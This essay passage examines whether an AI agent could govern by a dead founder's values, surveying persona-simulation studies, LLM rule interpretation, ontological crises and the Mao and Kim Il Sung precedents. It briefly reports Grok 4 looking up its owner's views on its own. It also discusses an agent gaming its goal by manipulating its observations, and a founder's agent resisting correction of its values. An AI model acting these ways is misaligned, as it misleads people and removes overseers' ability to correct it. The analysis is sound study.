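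Training a model on human answers, instead of just showing it a profile, gives mixed results. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% accuracy this way and reduced most of the distortions further. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other teams had trained, and both had become worse at recovering people's particular views. In one of them, the spread of answers had risen from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Its simulated people varied about as much as real people do, so the model would have passed a check for caricature that measured only variety, but it often assigned the differences to the wrong people.

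Park and colleagues trained their model on other participants' answers to the same questions. The founder's developers couldn't do quite the same, because too few other people have ruled her country and decided whether to admit its neighbour's troops. They could ask her citizens, but a model trained on those answers would learn the average citizen's views, and she may be building the agent because she doesn't trust her people to share her own.

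### Sounding like someone and deciding like them

People may trust a model of a leader mainly because it talks like the leader. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system that used ten years of one researcher's private messages could pass for him or her in conversation. The researcher's friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden participants and had to say which was the researcher. When the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance. The participants also discussed made-up problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and nobody tested whether the system would have made the researcher's decisions.

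*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) calls the missing quality *decision fidelity*. A simulation has it if simulated people, given the same history as real ones, make the same decisions in the same proportions. A stricter version requires this separately for the people who ended up buying and for those who didn't. Otherwise, a simulator could make the buyers too hesitant and the others too keen, and still look realistic on average.

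Models of US Federal Reserve officials illustrate the gap between style and decisions. The Fed's rate-setting committee decides eight times a year whether to raise, hold or cut interest rates. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built models of 17 of the committee's 19 members from their speeches, testimony, and meeting and press conference transcripts. When the models completed sentences from the members' real statements, a simple classifier had trouble telling the completions from the originals. On a scale where 0 means indistinguishable and 1 means always detectable, the models scored 0.23, while two samples of a member's own statements, compared with each other, scored 0.15.

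The researchers then tested the models on 32 real meetings between 2022 and 2025. For each one, they gave the models figures for inflation, unemployment and the current interest rate, and only statements that were already public. When asked directly how they would vote, the models predicted the outcome correctly 53% of the time, barely better than always guessing "hold", which was right 47% of the time. An index based on how strongly the models' answers leaned towards higher rates was right 69% of the time, but guessing that the committee would repeat its previous decision was right 78% of the time.

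A prediction is most useful when the committee changes course, which is also when repeating the last decision is always wrong. The index predicted two of the seven changes. It never predicted a cut, though the committee made six. The base model, GPT-4o mini, was small and already old, so a larger, newer one might do better. For meetings after GPT-4o mini's training data ended, the index was no more accurate than always guessing "hold", which suggests that the training data may have included some of the earlier outcomes.

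These models also had advantages that the founder's agent would lack. Interest rates move along a single scale, the committee faces much the same question every six or seven weeks, and its members often explain their decisions in public. The founder may decide about foreign soldiers only once in four years and keep her reasons to herself.

### Predicting politicians

Legislators are easier to test individually, because parliaments record how they vote. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) describes language models with access to members' tweets, and uses the tweets the models generate to predict votes and the chance that a member will cross party lines. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 important votes. They gave a model facts such as each member's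 name, age, country and party, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best version scored 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and mistaken predictions, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the majority vote.

National party was the strongest predictor, so the model was largely reproducing party lines. It almost never predicted an abstention, which is often a strategic choice, and it was least accurate for groups on the far left and far right. Kreutner and colleagues think models are less accurate at predicting people whose views differ from the models' own leanings. Without a politician to imitate, the best-performing model supported 43 of the 47 proposals. When the researchers replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite, it supported only 32, so whoever summarised the debate could sway the vote.

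A founder who rose to power through her own movement has no party line from which a model could infer her views, and a ruler who wants to fix her values forever is unlikely to be a moderate. Peng and colleagues also found their models more accurate for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues' results are more reassuring. With interviews and surveys, accuracy still varied by 5.2 percentage points between ideological groups, but people's own consistency varied by the same amount. Rich personal data may make up for much of a model's weakness in predicting unusual views, at least within the range of opinion among ordinary Americans.

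### Models built around leaders

Some organisations already have models built around particular leaders, or are working on them. China's internet regulator has supported a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine of China's leader. Meta has been developing an AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the CIA has a tool that lets its analysts question simulated foreign leaders. There seems to be no published test of how closely any of these models matches its subject. They would also need different tests, because a chatbot that teaches a doctrine only has to match the text, while a simulated foreign leader is of little use unless it predicts what the real one will do.

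Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted its owner's views without any known instruction to do so. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison 2025, *Grok*). In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it had no personal opinions and that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user who asked the same question, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it left Musk out and gave a long comparison of the arguments.

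Willison found nothing about Musk in the model's written instructions. He guessed that the model looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. The company said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that the model's answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

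This shows that a model can defer to a powerful person simply because it has information about who owns it. A founder's agent could end up deferring in the same way to whoever controls its computers after her death, even if she welcomed its deference to her. The answers were not an attempt to reproduce Musk's judgment, and nobody compared them with what he would have said.

The episode also shows what can happen when a model looks itself up. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by telling it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. An agent that had to find out what its founder thought about something she never discussed might do the same kind of search, and the most widely repeated stories about a ruler usually come from her admirers and her enemies. Her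 developers could restrict it to an archive she had approved, but the archive would contain nothing on the new question. The agent would then have to infer her view, with the weaknesses that Peng and colleagues measured.

### From survey answers to decisions of state

Even an excellent survey score would leave a lot unknown about how an agent would govern, partly because surveys count every question equally. The founder might agree with the average citizen on 90 questions out of 100, while the other ten include her ban on soldiers, her farm policy and her religious laws. A model that always gave the average answer would then be 90% accurate but wrong about everything she built it for. Getting one of those ten questions right would raise its accuracy only to 91%. Her developers should therefore ignore the total and look at the questions on which she is unusual.

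Survey questions also come with a short list of answers, while much of a ruler's skill lies in finding an option that nobody has offered her, such as letting the engineers in under her own officers. Participants answer alone, in a few seconds, with no advisers, no secret reports and no reason to fear the result. Park and colleagues' money games were slightly closer to real decisions, and in those games the interviews no longer improved the model's predictions.

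Governing also involves a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with human participants in four simulated international crises. The models' choices resembled the humans' at first but diverged in later rounds, and the models' reasoning was strongly cooperative. The study tested general-purpose models, not models of particular people, but if a model of the founder kept some of this cooperative tendency, her agent might make a small concession to an ally in the first week of a crisis and be hosting the ally's troops by the fourth week.

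Models may also underestimate how much events change people. Zhang and Ma simulated participants in a study that had followed people through the Covid-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date and a description of what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly improved their predictions. A ruler might have quite different views on foreign help in the third week of an epidemic than she had in her interviews. The snapshot would need to include how she thinks under pressure, which the developers could learn only by having seen it.

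Retest agreement is hard to measure for decisions of state. Researchers can ask someone about taxes twice, but no ruler faces the same invasion twice, and even if she did, her memory of the first would influence her second decision. Without this benchmark, the agent's developers could not tell whether it had misread her or whether she might have decided either way.

The developers could run a more realistic test while she was alive by holding back some of her real decisions, giving the agent the reports she had at the time, and comparing its choices with hers. They would have to keep the outcomes out of its training data. The Federal Reserve study shows that they would also have to compare the agent with a rule that repeats her last decision. She refused foreign soldiers in all eleven of her past decisions about them, so a program that always refused would match her every time, and no agent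 could beat it on those decisions, however well it reproduced her judgment. To find out whether the agent could predict when she would accept foreign soldiers, the developers would have to put new cases to both of them and take her word for what she would do.

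## Cases the founder never imagined

Developers can ask the founder about hypothetical cases only while she is alive. Eventually her agent will face a case that nobody thought of, and it will have to work out what her values require without asking her.

### The absent doctor

Lawmakers have always faced cases they didn't foresee. Plato's *Statesman*, in Harold Fowler's 1925 translation, compares fixed law to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who lets nobody act against his orders or even ask a question. The main speaker argues that people and situations differ too much, and change too often, for one simple rule to suit everyone for all time. He imagines a doctor who expects a long absence and leaves his patients written instructions. The doctor comes home early and finds that the winds have changed and a different treatment would now be better. It would be ridiculous for him to insist on the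 old instructions just because he had written them.

The founder will not return to revise her instructions. If her agent only enforces her specification, it resembles the written instructions a doctor leaves for patients while away. If it adapts the specification as she would have, it is more like a colleague the doctor trained to take over those patients. Plato would rather have a ruler like a ship's captain, who relies on expertise instead of written rules and does whatever is best for the people on board. The founder instead wants an agent that keeps pursuing the goals she chose, even if a wiser ruler would abandon them.

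Plato also thinks lawmakers have to write general rules because nobody could sit beside each citizen all his life and tell him what to do. An AI agent with enough copies could do that, and give every farm its own instructions. But the copies would still be following rules the founder wrote before she knew what would happen.

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle keeps the law but lets judges correct it. Some matters are too varied for any general rule to get right, so a lawgiver states what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes fail. When it does, the judge should rule as the lawgiver would if he were present, and as he would have written the law if he had thought of the case. Aristotle compares such rulings to the lead rulers that masons on Lesbos bent to fit each stone.

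He treats these as one test, but they can give different answers. Suppose an earthquake buries a border town, and the only rescue teams nearby belong to a foreign army. If the founder were present, she might let them in. Yet when she wrote the ban, she might have refused to add an exception for disasters, because a hostile neighbour could use it as a pretext. The agent has to know whether to follow what she would decide during the disaster or what she would have decided when she wrote the ban.

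### Unclear edges and unclear aims

Aristotle's method works when the lawgiver's aim was clear and only the wording was too broad. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the aim itself is often unclear. He argued that a general word has a core of plain cases and an edge of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the ambulance as a case courts would find hard.

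*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) quotes the two handicaps Hart saw in any attempt to regulate the future: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The founder was ignorant of fact if she didn't know that machines would one day guard ports. Her aim was indeterminate if she never decided whether she objected to foreign people or to foreign force, because in her lifetime the two always arrived together. Even a perfect record of her mind would not supply that decision, because she never made it. Hart thought a judge in such a case has to weigh the competing interests and choose, and that the choice makes the aim more definite. An agent that did this would be adding to the founder's values.

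Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that judges have less freedom than this. His distinction between a concept and a conception matters for how the founder should write her specification. A father who tells his children to treat people fairly has some examples in mind, but he isn't asking them to copy those examples. If they later convince him that one of his habits was unfair, they have followed his instruction. He gave them the *concept* of fairness, and his view of what fairness requires is one *conception* of it.

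The founder's commitments mix concepts and conceptions. "No foreign soldier may enter" leaves fairly little room for reinterpretation, but people can long disagree about what it takes to "honour" a religion. If she meant the concept of honouring, her agent might conclude that paying the priests from taxes, as she did, dishonoured the religion, and stop the payments. If she meant her own conception of it, the agent should keep paying. A founder who wants an unchanging agent presumably means her conceptions, but she will tend to write in concepts, as most people do when they say what matters to them.

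Caputo compares AI models trained on principles to the judges Dworkin describes, who look for the principles behind past decisions. When several readings fit those decisions equally well, a judge chooses among them by considering values such as justice. The founder's agent would also have to choose when several readings fit her record equally well. If it used its own sense of justice, it would bring in values that aren't hers. But it might not be able to use hers, because her record may leave her sense of justice unclear.

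### Sugar, machines and reformers

The agent could follow the founder's words, their purpose, or a prediction of how she would react. A company might want to build domestic factories that use microbes to turn imported sugar into protein. A foreign shipping firm might offer to guard the main port with its own armed machines and no people. Reformers who say that the priests have corrupted the old religion might win over most believers and ask for the temples.

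| Case | Her words | Her purpose | Her predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein made at home from imported sugar | Unclear, because sugar is itself a food | Allow it with large enough stores, if she feared a blockade | Refuse |
| Port guarded by foreign-owned machines | Allow | Refuse, unless she only feared conquest and her officers control the machines | Refuse, if the model treats them as troops |
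| Reformers who want the temples | Unclear, perhaps favouring the reformers | Depends on whether she valued unity, heritage or truth | Leave the temples to the priests |

Her rule was that the country grows all its own food. The microbes are grown at home, but the sugar they need is imported. Under a strict reading, the factories would pass easily if they used imported natural gas instead, because gas isn't food, but she is unlikely to have cared about that difference. If she feared a blockade, what matters is how long the country could hold out. A five-year stockpile of sugar might make it safer than wheat fields that need imported fertiliser every spring. If she thought a people ought to feed itself, the agent has to decide whether running the factories counts as doing so. A model of her based on her many speeches about wheat and villages would probably predict disgust. But if she had once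 felt the same about tractors and later bought thousands of them, her first reaction would be poor evidence of the policy she would adopt.

Her farms' use of imported fertiliser doesn't settle the matter. It may show that she accepted imported inputs as long as the food itself grew at home, or only that nobody ever pointed out the fertiliser to her.

The machines at the port pass a literal test, because a machine isn't a soldier, at least in the sense the word had when she used it. Courts face the same problem with ordinary contracts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a royalty dispute over whether "other affiliates" meant only the affiliates a company had at the time of the agreement or also later ones. AI models that other researchers tested read the phrase as including later ones. Read the same way, "soldier" would include whatever does a soldier's work in later centuries.

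The ban's purpose would give a clearer answer, but nobody knows what it was. If the founder feared conquest, she could accept the machines under her own officers' control, but she would refuse them even then if she thought a proud people should guard itself. A behavioural model trained on her eleven refusals would probably predict a twelfth, though all eleven concerned people in uniform rather than machines. If she had leased foreign patrol boats and the model were also trained on that decision, it might predict that she would accept the machines when someone described them as harbour equipment.

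In the quarrel over the temples, both sides say they represent the old religion, and the reformers may have the better claim if they want to return to the earliest texts. If the founder valued the religion because it united the country, the agent should look for the settlement that divides people least. If she valued it as heritage, the agent should protect the ceremonies and buildings. If she thought it was true, the agent has to work out which side's theology is right. The agent would probably predict that she would side with the priests, who were her friends for forty years, but her choice might reflect their loyalty to her more than her faith.

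Any ruling would also change the religion the agent is trying to preserve. Believers used to settle their own quarrels, sometimes by splitting. Once the agent decides who holds the temples, they will direct their arguments at the agent, and the religion may gradually become whatever the agent recognises.

### Whether any fact settles it

The founder could leave an instruction to follow her purpose whenever it conflicts with her words. That would help at the port, but she could describe the purpose of her ban as keeping out foreign soldiers, keeping out foreign force, keeping the country independent, or keeping its people safe. If the purpose is safety, a reliable enough foreign garrison would be welcome. Her instruction leaves open how general a purpose the agent should look for, and a further instruction about that would raise the same kind of question.

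The founder might say that the right answer is whatever she would have said. This works if she would have given the same answer however the question was put to her. But if she would refuse a shipment described as "foreign armed machines" and accept the same shipment described as "leased harbour equipment", both answers are hers, and it is hard to see what other fact about her could make one of them the right one.

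The agent may be uncertain because the founder had a view she never shared, or because she never had one. In the first case, the agent's ruling is right or wrong even if nobody ever finds out which. In the second, which Hart's account suggests will be common, there is no view to discover, so the agent has to make the decision itself.

The AI might still decide acceptably in a case the founder never imagined. If a ruler would have been content with any of several answers, a minister who chooses one of them isn't disloyal. The danger is that such decisions build on one another. If imported sugar is acceptable as a raw material, then perhaps so is imported protein powder that factories press into loaves, and then imported flour that bakers turn into bread. The founder might not have minded any single step but been horrified by the result.

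To guard against this, the agent could label every ruling as a finding about the founder's values or a decision of its own, and give its own decisions no weight in later cases. The founder could also name someone else, such as a council of citizens, to decide whatever her values leave open. Somebody has to make these decisions, and the agent has no special claim to make them when her values don't settle the matter, though a founder who distrusts all her heirs may not like handing them to others.

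### When the concepts themselves change

In those cases the agent still shares the founder's basic picture of the world and only has to fit new objects into it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when that picture changes. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal has no clear meaning. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new model at all.

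De Blanc proposes to translate the goal by matching the two models. For each state in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. It looks for the match that lets each model best predict what the other predicts, both about what the agent will observe and about what its actions will do. It then scores the new state by the old states it corresponds to:

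value of new state = sum, over old states, of (probability of a match × value of the old state)

In a small test, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The method matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent should still walk to the end, as most people would expect.

The end of a corridor is easier to recognise than the middle. In de Blanc's results, the new middle position matched the old second and third positions about equally. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old second position, the new second position would be worth 1 and the new middle position about 0.5 (0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0).

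The founder's ban on foreign soldiers could run into the same difficulty, because it assumes that everyone belongs to one country. Two centuries later, people might belong to several self-governing networks at once, and half her citizens might belong to one that keeps its own troops. De Blanc's method might score those troops as about half foreign. But the agent has to either admit them or turn them away, and the founder never said how foreign a soldier has to be for the ban to apply.

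De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor example, the program reached several solutions, depending on where it started, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. Copies of the agent that searched separately might therefore translate the founder's goal differently.

Developers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since the form of its observations needn't change when its theories do. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate its observations instead of changing the world. If the founder's agent had the goal of receiving no reports of foreign soldiers, it could succeed by closing the border posts. Resetting the agent doesn't avoid the crisis either. A fresh copy would have the founder's original idea of "foreign", so someone would have to explain the networks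 to it in terms it understood, and that would already be most of the translation.

De Blanc points out that people also go through ontological crises, and suggests studying how they resolve them. The founder may have had one, perhaps when satellites and computer networks changed what it meant to cross a border. The AI's developers should look for such episodes, because they are the best evidence of how she would apply an old commitment after her understanding of the world changed.

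### How AI systems apply written values

Some judges already consult AI models about what words mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* mentions Kevin Newsom, an American judge who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". A model trained on human writing is well placed to describe how people ordinarily use a word, but applying a rule takes more than knowing ordinary usage.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, play a robot that ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading in the city, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, on the grounds that keeping them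 longer might do more harm.

He and colleagues then asked five smaller open models whether AI replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85%. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement generally fell when the researchers told the models how to interpret the rules, for instance narrowly or broadly. A founder should therefore write down both her rules and how she wants her agent to interpret them.

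Stronger models also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full published specification for its models and asked them to judge 5,000 replies against it. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies. The three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had chosen requests that set one value against another, so agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher.

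Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change and got one. o3 judged the reply acceptable because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both are reasonable readings of a duty to be factual. If the keepers of the founder's agent replaced its model with a newer one, the country could get different laws even if her specification stayed the same.

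The wording of a rule can also change how a model applies it. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six inexpensive models judge counselling conversations against rules in Korean and English. Changing a rule's grammar but not its meaning changed a model's verdict in 11% to 15% of cases. One model, applying a rule against ending without a summary, correctly noted that the counsellor had given one, then ruled that this broke the rule. In 36 cases where the literal reading differed from the intended one, the models took the literal reading 43% to 92% of the time. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, was much more consistent across wordings, but it also did more reasoning, so the cause is unclear.

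A founder who writes more rules to cover more cases may find that the AI applies each rule less strictly. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification, asking about each rule first alone and then among all the others. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, and the models were nearly always more lenient when they saw all the rules together. One rule they applied more leniently was to act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

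Liao and colleagues also counted how often a model's verdict on the whole set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the separate rules. This rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of the rise may come from the larger number of checks. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one of 57 would raise one 44% of the time. Some leniency in the verdict on the whole set may also be sensible, since lawyers interpret each clause of a statute in light of the others. But the founder would not want a hundred clauses about harbours and harvests to weaken her ban on soldiers. She could have a separate copy of the agent check every major decision against the ban alone.

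Translating her rules into formal logic would make them more predictable, but somebody would have to settle the ambiguities first. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten provisions of European Union law into decision trees. A program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different outcomes. About half of the pairs that overlapped enough for a useful comparison disagreed on at least one combination. In one case, the models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system, sold to police forces, that sorts people by race from their facial geometry. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read that clause differently from each other.

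The founder's developers could use this method to find cases to ask her about while she is alive. It would miss any mistake that all the models shared, as would comparing agents built by separate teams.

The AI could rule consistently and still rule differently from the founder. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and to law students. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was, which should have made no legal difference, and in whether precedent supported the conviction. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent less weight, while GPT-4o and the students followed precedent. Tests of many other models largely confirmed the result. If the founder often bent her rules for people she pitied, an AI that ruled as GPT-4o did would be stricter than she was.

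An agent might also refer to her values without giving them much weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how far patients' stated preferences change the medical advice of four models. The models advised on one cancer patient and one patient with chest discomfort, first with no stated preference and then with each of twelve preferences, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, out of a possible 4.

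With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the patient's wishes. This was a small pilot with two patients, one run of each test, and ratings that the models gave themselves. Also, not every preference should change how aggressive a treatment is. Even so, the pilot suggests a good test for the founder's agent. Her developers could remove or reverse her values in its instructions and see how much its rulings change. If the rulings barely change, they mostly reflect the underlying model, even if they often quote her.

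### Giving reasons

Anthropic's earlier constitution for its Claude models, which He and colleagues tested, was largely a list of standalone principles. The January 2026 version mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that the model can apply those reasons in situations Anthropic didn't foresee. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters.

The founder could write in the same way. "No foreign soldier may enter, because a neighbour whose troops are here may never take them away" would help the agent decide about the machines at the port. They aren't soldiers, but the reason for the ban applies if the country couldn't make their owner remove them. That reason counts much less against a rescue team that will leave in a month.

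Reasons also give the agent grounds for making exceptions. If a foreign general offered convincing guarantees that his division would leave, an agent that cared only about the reason for the ban on soldiers would have to consider the offer. The founder would need to decide whether each commitment's reason can override the rule. She might make the ban firm but let the agent change the farm policy if it stopped serving its purpose. She would also have to know her own reasons. A false reason, such as one based on a betrayal that never happened, could mislead the agent more than a rule given without a reason.

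Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and retrain its models when an explanation works badly. The constitution says Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The founder's agent might have the same faults, but it would resist anyone who tried to correct its values after her death.

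### Preventing new cases

An agent that can't interpret new cases reliably could try to stop them from arising. In a Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe this as an extreme option for an institution that never wants to face a dilemma it hasn't considered in advance. The institution would halt technological progress and all other social change, as far as its power allowed, so that its old values always applied to a familiar world. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. A milder option is to stop only philosophical inquiry. New technologies would then still raise new cases, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that technology alone would change an institution's values much.

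They mention one drawback: a society that stops inventing might never be able to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. That would matter little to a founder who thinks in centuries. They also cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If that risk stayed the same because nobody developed better defences, it would add up to 0.03% over 300 years and 63% over a million years (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

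The more immediate harms would probably trouble her more. Crop diseases evolve whether or not people invent anything. If a new blight attacked the wheat after the agent had banned plant breeding, the country might have to import food, which would defeat one of the values the ban was meant to protect. Her people would also keep dying of diseases that researchers elsewhere had learned to cure.

Her agent also governs only one small country. It could stop inventors at home but not abroad, where the machines at the port came from. To prevent every new case, it would have to seal the borders or control its neighbours. The founder wanted to keep foreign soldiers out, but she never asked to rule the countries they came from.

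Stopping new ideas would be harder still. The reformers needed only old books, not new technology. To prevent such a movement, the agent would have to control what believers read and discuss. That might keep the temples as they were, but it would not count as honouring the religion if the founder cared whether people worshipped sincerely.

Some founders would accept all this, because they consider any departure from their commitments worse than poverty or early death. Most probably would not, since they hold their commitments partly for the sake of the people who would suffer. The founder's developers should ask her how many deaths from a curable disease she would accept to spare her agent one uncertain ruling about the port.

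She might prefer a slower version, in which the agent allows one sugar plant for ten years, studies the effects, and keeps the power to close it. This would do far less harm than a complete halt and would give the agent some evidence to judge by. But if the harvest failed in the second year, an agent that waited for the trial to end before allowing more plants would be choosing to let people go hungry.

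## What happened when successors were bound to a dead founder's words

No AI system has yet governed by a dead ruler's values, but people have tried to. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors in China promised to uphold whatever he had decided. North Korea made Kim Il Sung its president for eternity four years after his death. On a much smaller scale, a Pennsylvania art collector ordered that his pictures stay where he had hung them, and a judge had to decide what to do when the money ran out.

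### China: whatever Mao decided

On 7 February 1977, five months after Mao's death, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* printed a pledge that became known as the "Two Whatevers". Its first half was "we firmly uphold whatever policy decisions Chairman Mao made", as given in the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981). The second half promised to follow whatever instructions he had given.

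The pledge immediately became an obstacle to bringing back Deng Xiaoping. Mao had removed him from office in 1976, and much of the Party's leadership wanted him to return. In a May 1977 talk, published as *The “Two Whatevers” Do Not Accord With Marxism*, Deng pointed out that if the principle were correct, nothing could justify his return. He argued that nobody could take what Mao had said about one question, place or time and apply it mechanically to another. He also used Mao's own words to show that Mao had not wanted people to obey everything he said. Mao had admitted to mistakes, and had said he would be happy if later generations rated his work as 70% achievements and 30% mistakes.

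The pledge had a similar problem built into it. The editorial containing the pledge told officials to study a speech Mao gave in 1956. In the version the Party published two months later, Mao warned that following every sentence, even of Marx's, would lead to a mess. An official who obeyed all of Mao's instructions would have had to obey that one too.

Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, reject the usual account that Mao's successor Hua Guofeng used the slogan to keep Deng out of power. The Politburo had agreed on Deng's return on 6 January, a month before the editorial appeared. The drafters added the slogan late in their work, and it vanished from the press within 11 days. Hua and his colleagues had just arrested Mao's widow and were already moving away from his policies, so they wanted to reassure a public that still revered him. If Teiwes and Sun are right, we can learn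 little from the episode about what happens when successors sincerely try to obey a dead founder, but more about why they might say they are obeying him.

Deng proposed that the Party instead follow a "comprehensive and accurate" understanding of Mao's thought. This seems to avoid literalism, but Teiwes and Sun point out that the leadership could also use it to justify any policy, because the leadership decided which understanding was accurate. Some of the loudest critics of the Two Whatevers later thought the new formula was as bad or worse.

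In May 1978 theorists at the Central Party School published an article arguing that practice is the sole criterion of truth, meaning that a policy should be judged by its results, whoever first proposed it. Wang Dongxing, the leader in charge of propaganda, reacted angrily, and the dispute was heated for about seven weeks. By the end of the year the Party had officially accepted the article's position. But at the conference where it did so, the leaders first agreed to rehabilitate officials Mao had purged, and only then turned to the theory. The new principle mostly gave them a respectable reason for what they had already decided to do.

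It also had limits. In March 1979 Deng announced four principles that everybody had to uphold, one of which was Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. The liberal theorist Su Shaozhi complained that Deng had "whatevered" Mao himself.

The Party gave its formal verdict on Mao in the 1981 resolution. Deng and his ally Hu Yaobang presided over the drafting, according to an editorial note to Deng's *Remarks On Successive Drafts of the "Resolution On Certain Questions"* (1981). The Central Committee concluded that Mao had made gross mistakes during the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign he launched in 1966, but that his contributions far outweighed them. It also defined Mao Zedong Thought as the "collective wisdom" of the Party, to which many other leaders had contributed. This definition let the Party keep Mao Zedong Thought while rejecting many of Mao's own ideas. The Party had already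 dropped his slogan about class struggle and made economic modernisation its main task.

The resolution also blamed Hua for the Two Whatevers and for trying to suppress the 1978 debate, though Teiwes and Sun find no evidence that he tried to suppress it. The people who won the argument over Mao's words also controlled its official history for the next 27 years. On his deathbed in 2008, Hua asked the Party to acknowledge that he had neither blocked Deng's return nor made the Two Whatevers its guiding ideology, and the Party quietly stopped making those claims.

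With a snapshot of Mao's values, his successors would not have had to choose among decades of his contradictory statements. But a snapshot from his last year would have captured his views when he dismissed Deng and defended the Cultural Revolution, while the Party preferred the more moderate Mao of the mid-1950s. A successor agent built in 1976 would have been more faithful to Mao's final views than the Party was, and most Chinese people would probably have been much worse off. Someone building such an agent late in life should at least ask which of her earlier selves would object.

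### North Korea: the eternal president

Kim Il Sung, who founded North Korea, died in July 1994. His son Kim Jong Il then governed in the name of his father's "bequeathed instructions". The state revised its constitution in 1998. The new preamble, reproduced in Constitute Project's *Korea (Democratic People's Republic of) 1972 (rev. 1998)*, committed the people to upholding Kim Il Sung as "the eternal President of the Republic" and carrying forward his ideas. Columbia Law School's *1998* notes that this prevented any successor from ever holding his title. Kim Jong Il ruled as head of the National Defence Commission instead.

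State media later reported that Kim Jong Il had drafted the preamble himself, which KCNA (2022) presents as a story of filial devotion. If that is true, he wrote the rule that was supposed to bind him. He also gave the country's highest office to somebody who could never contradict him.

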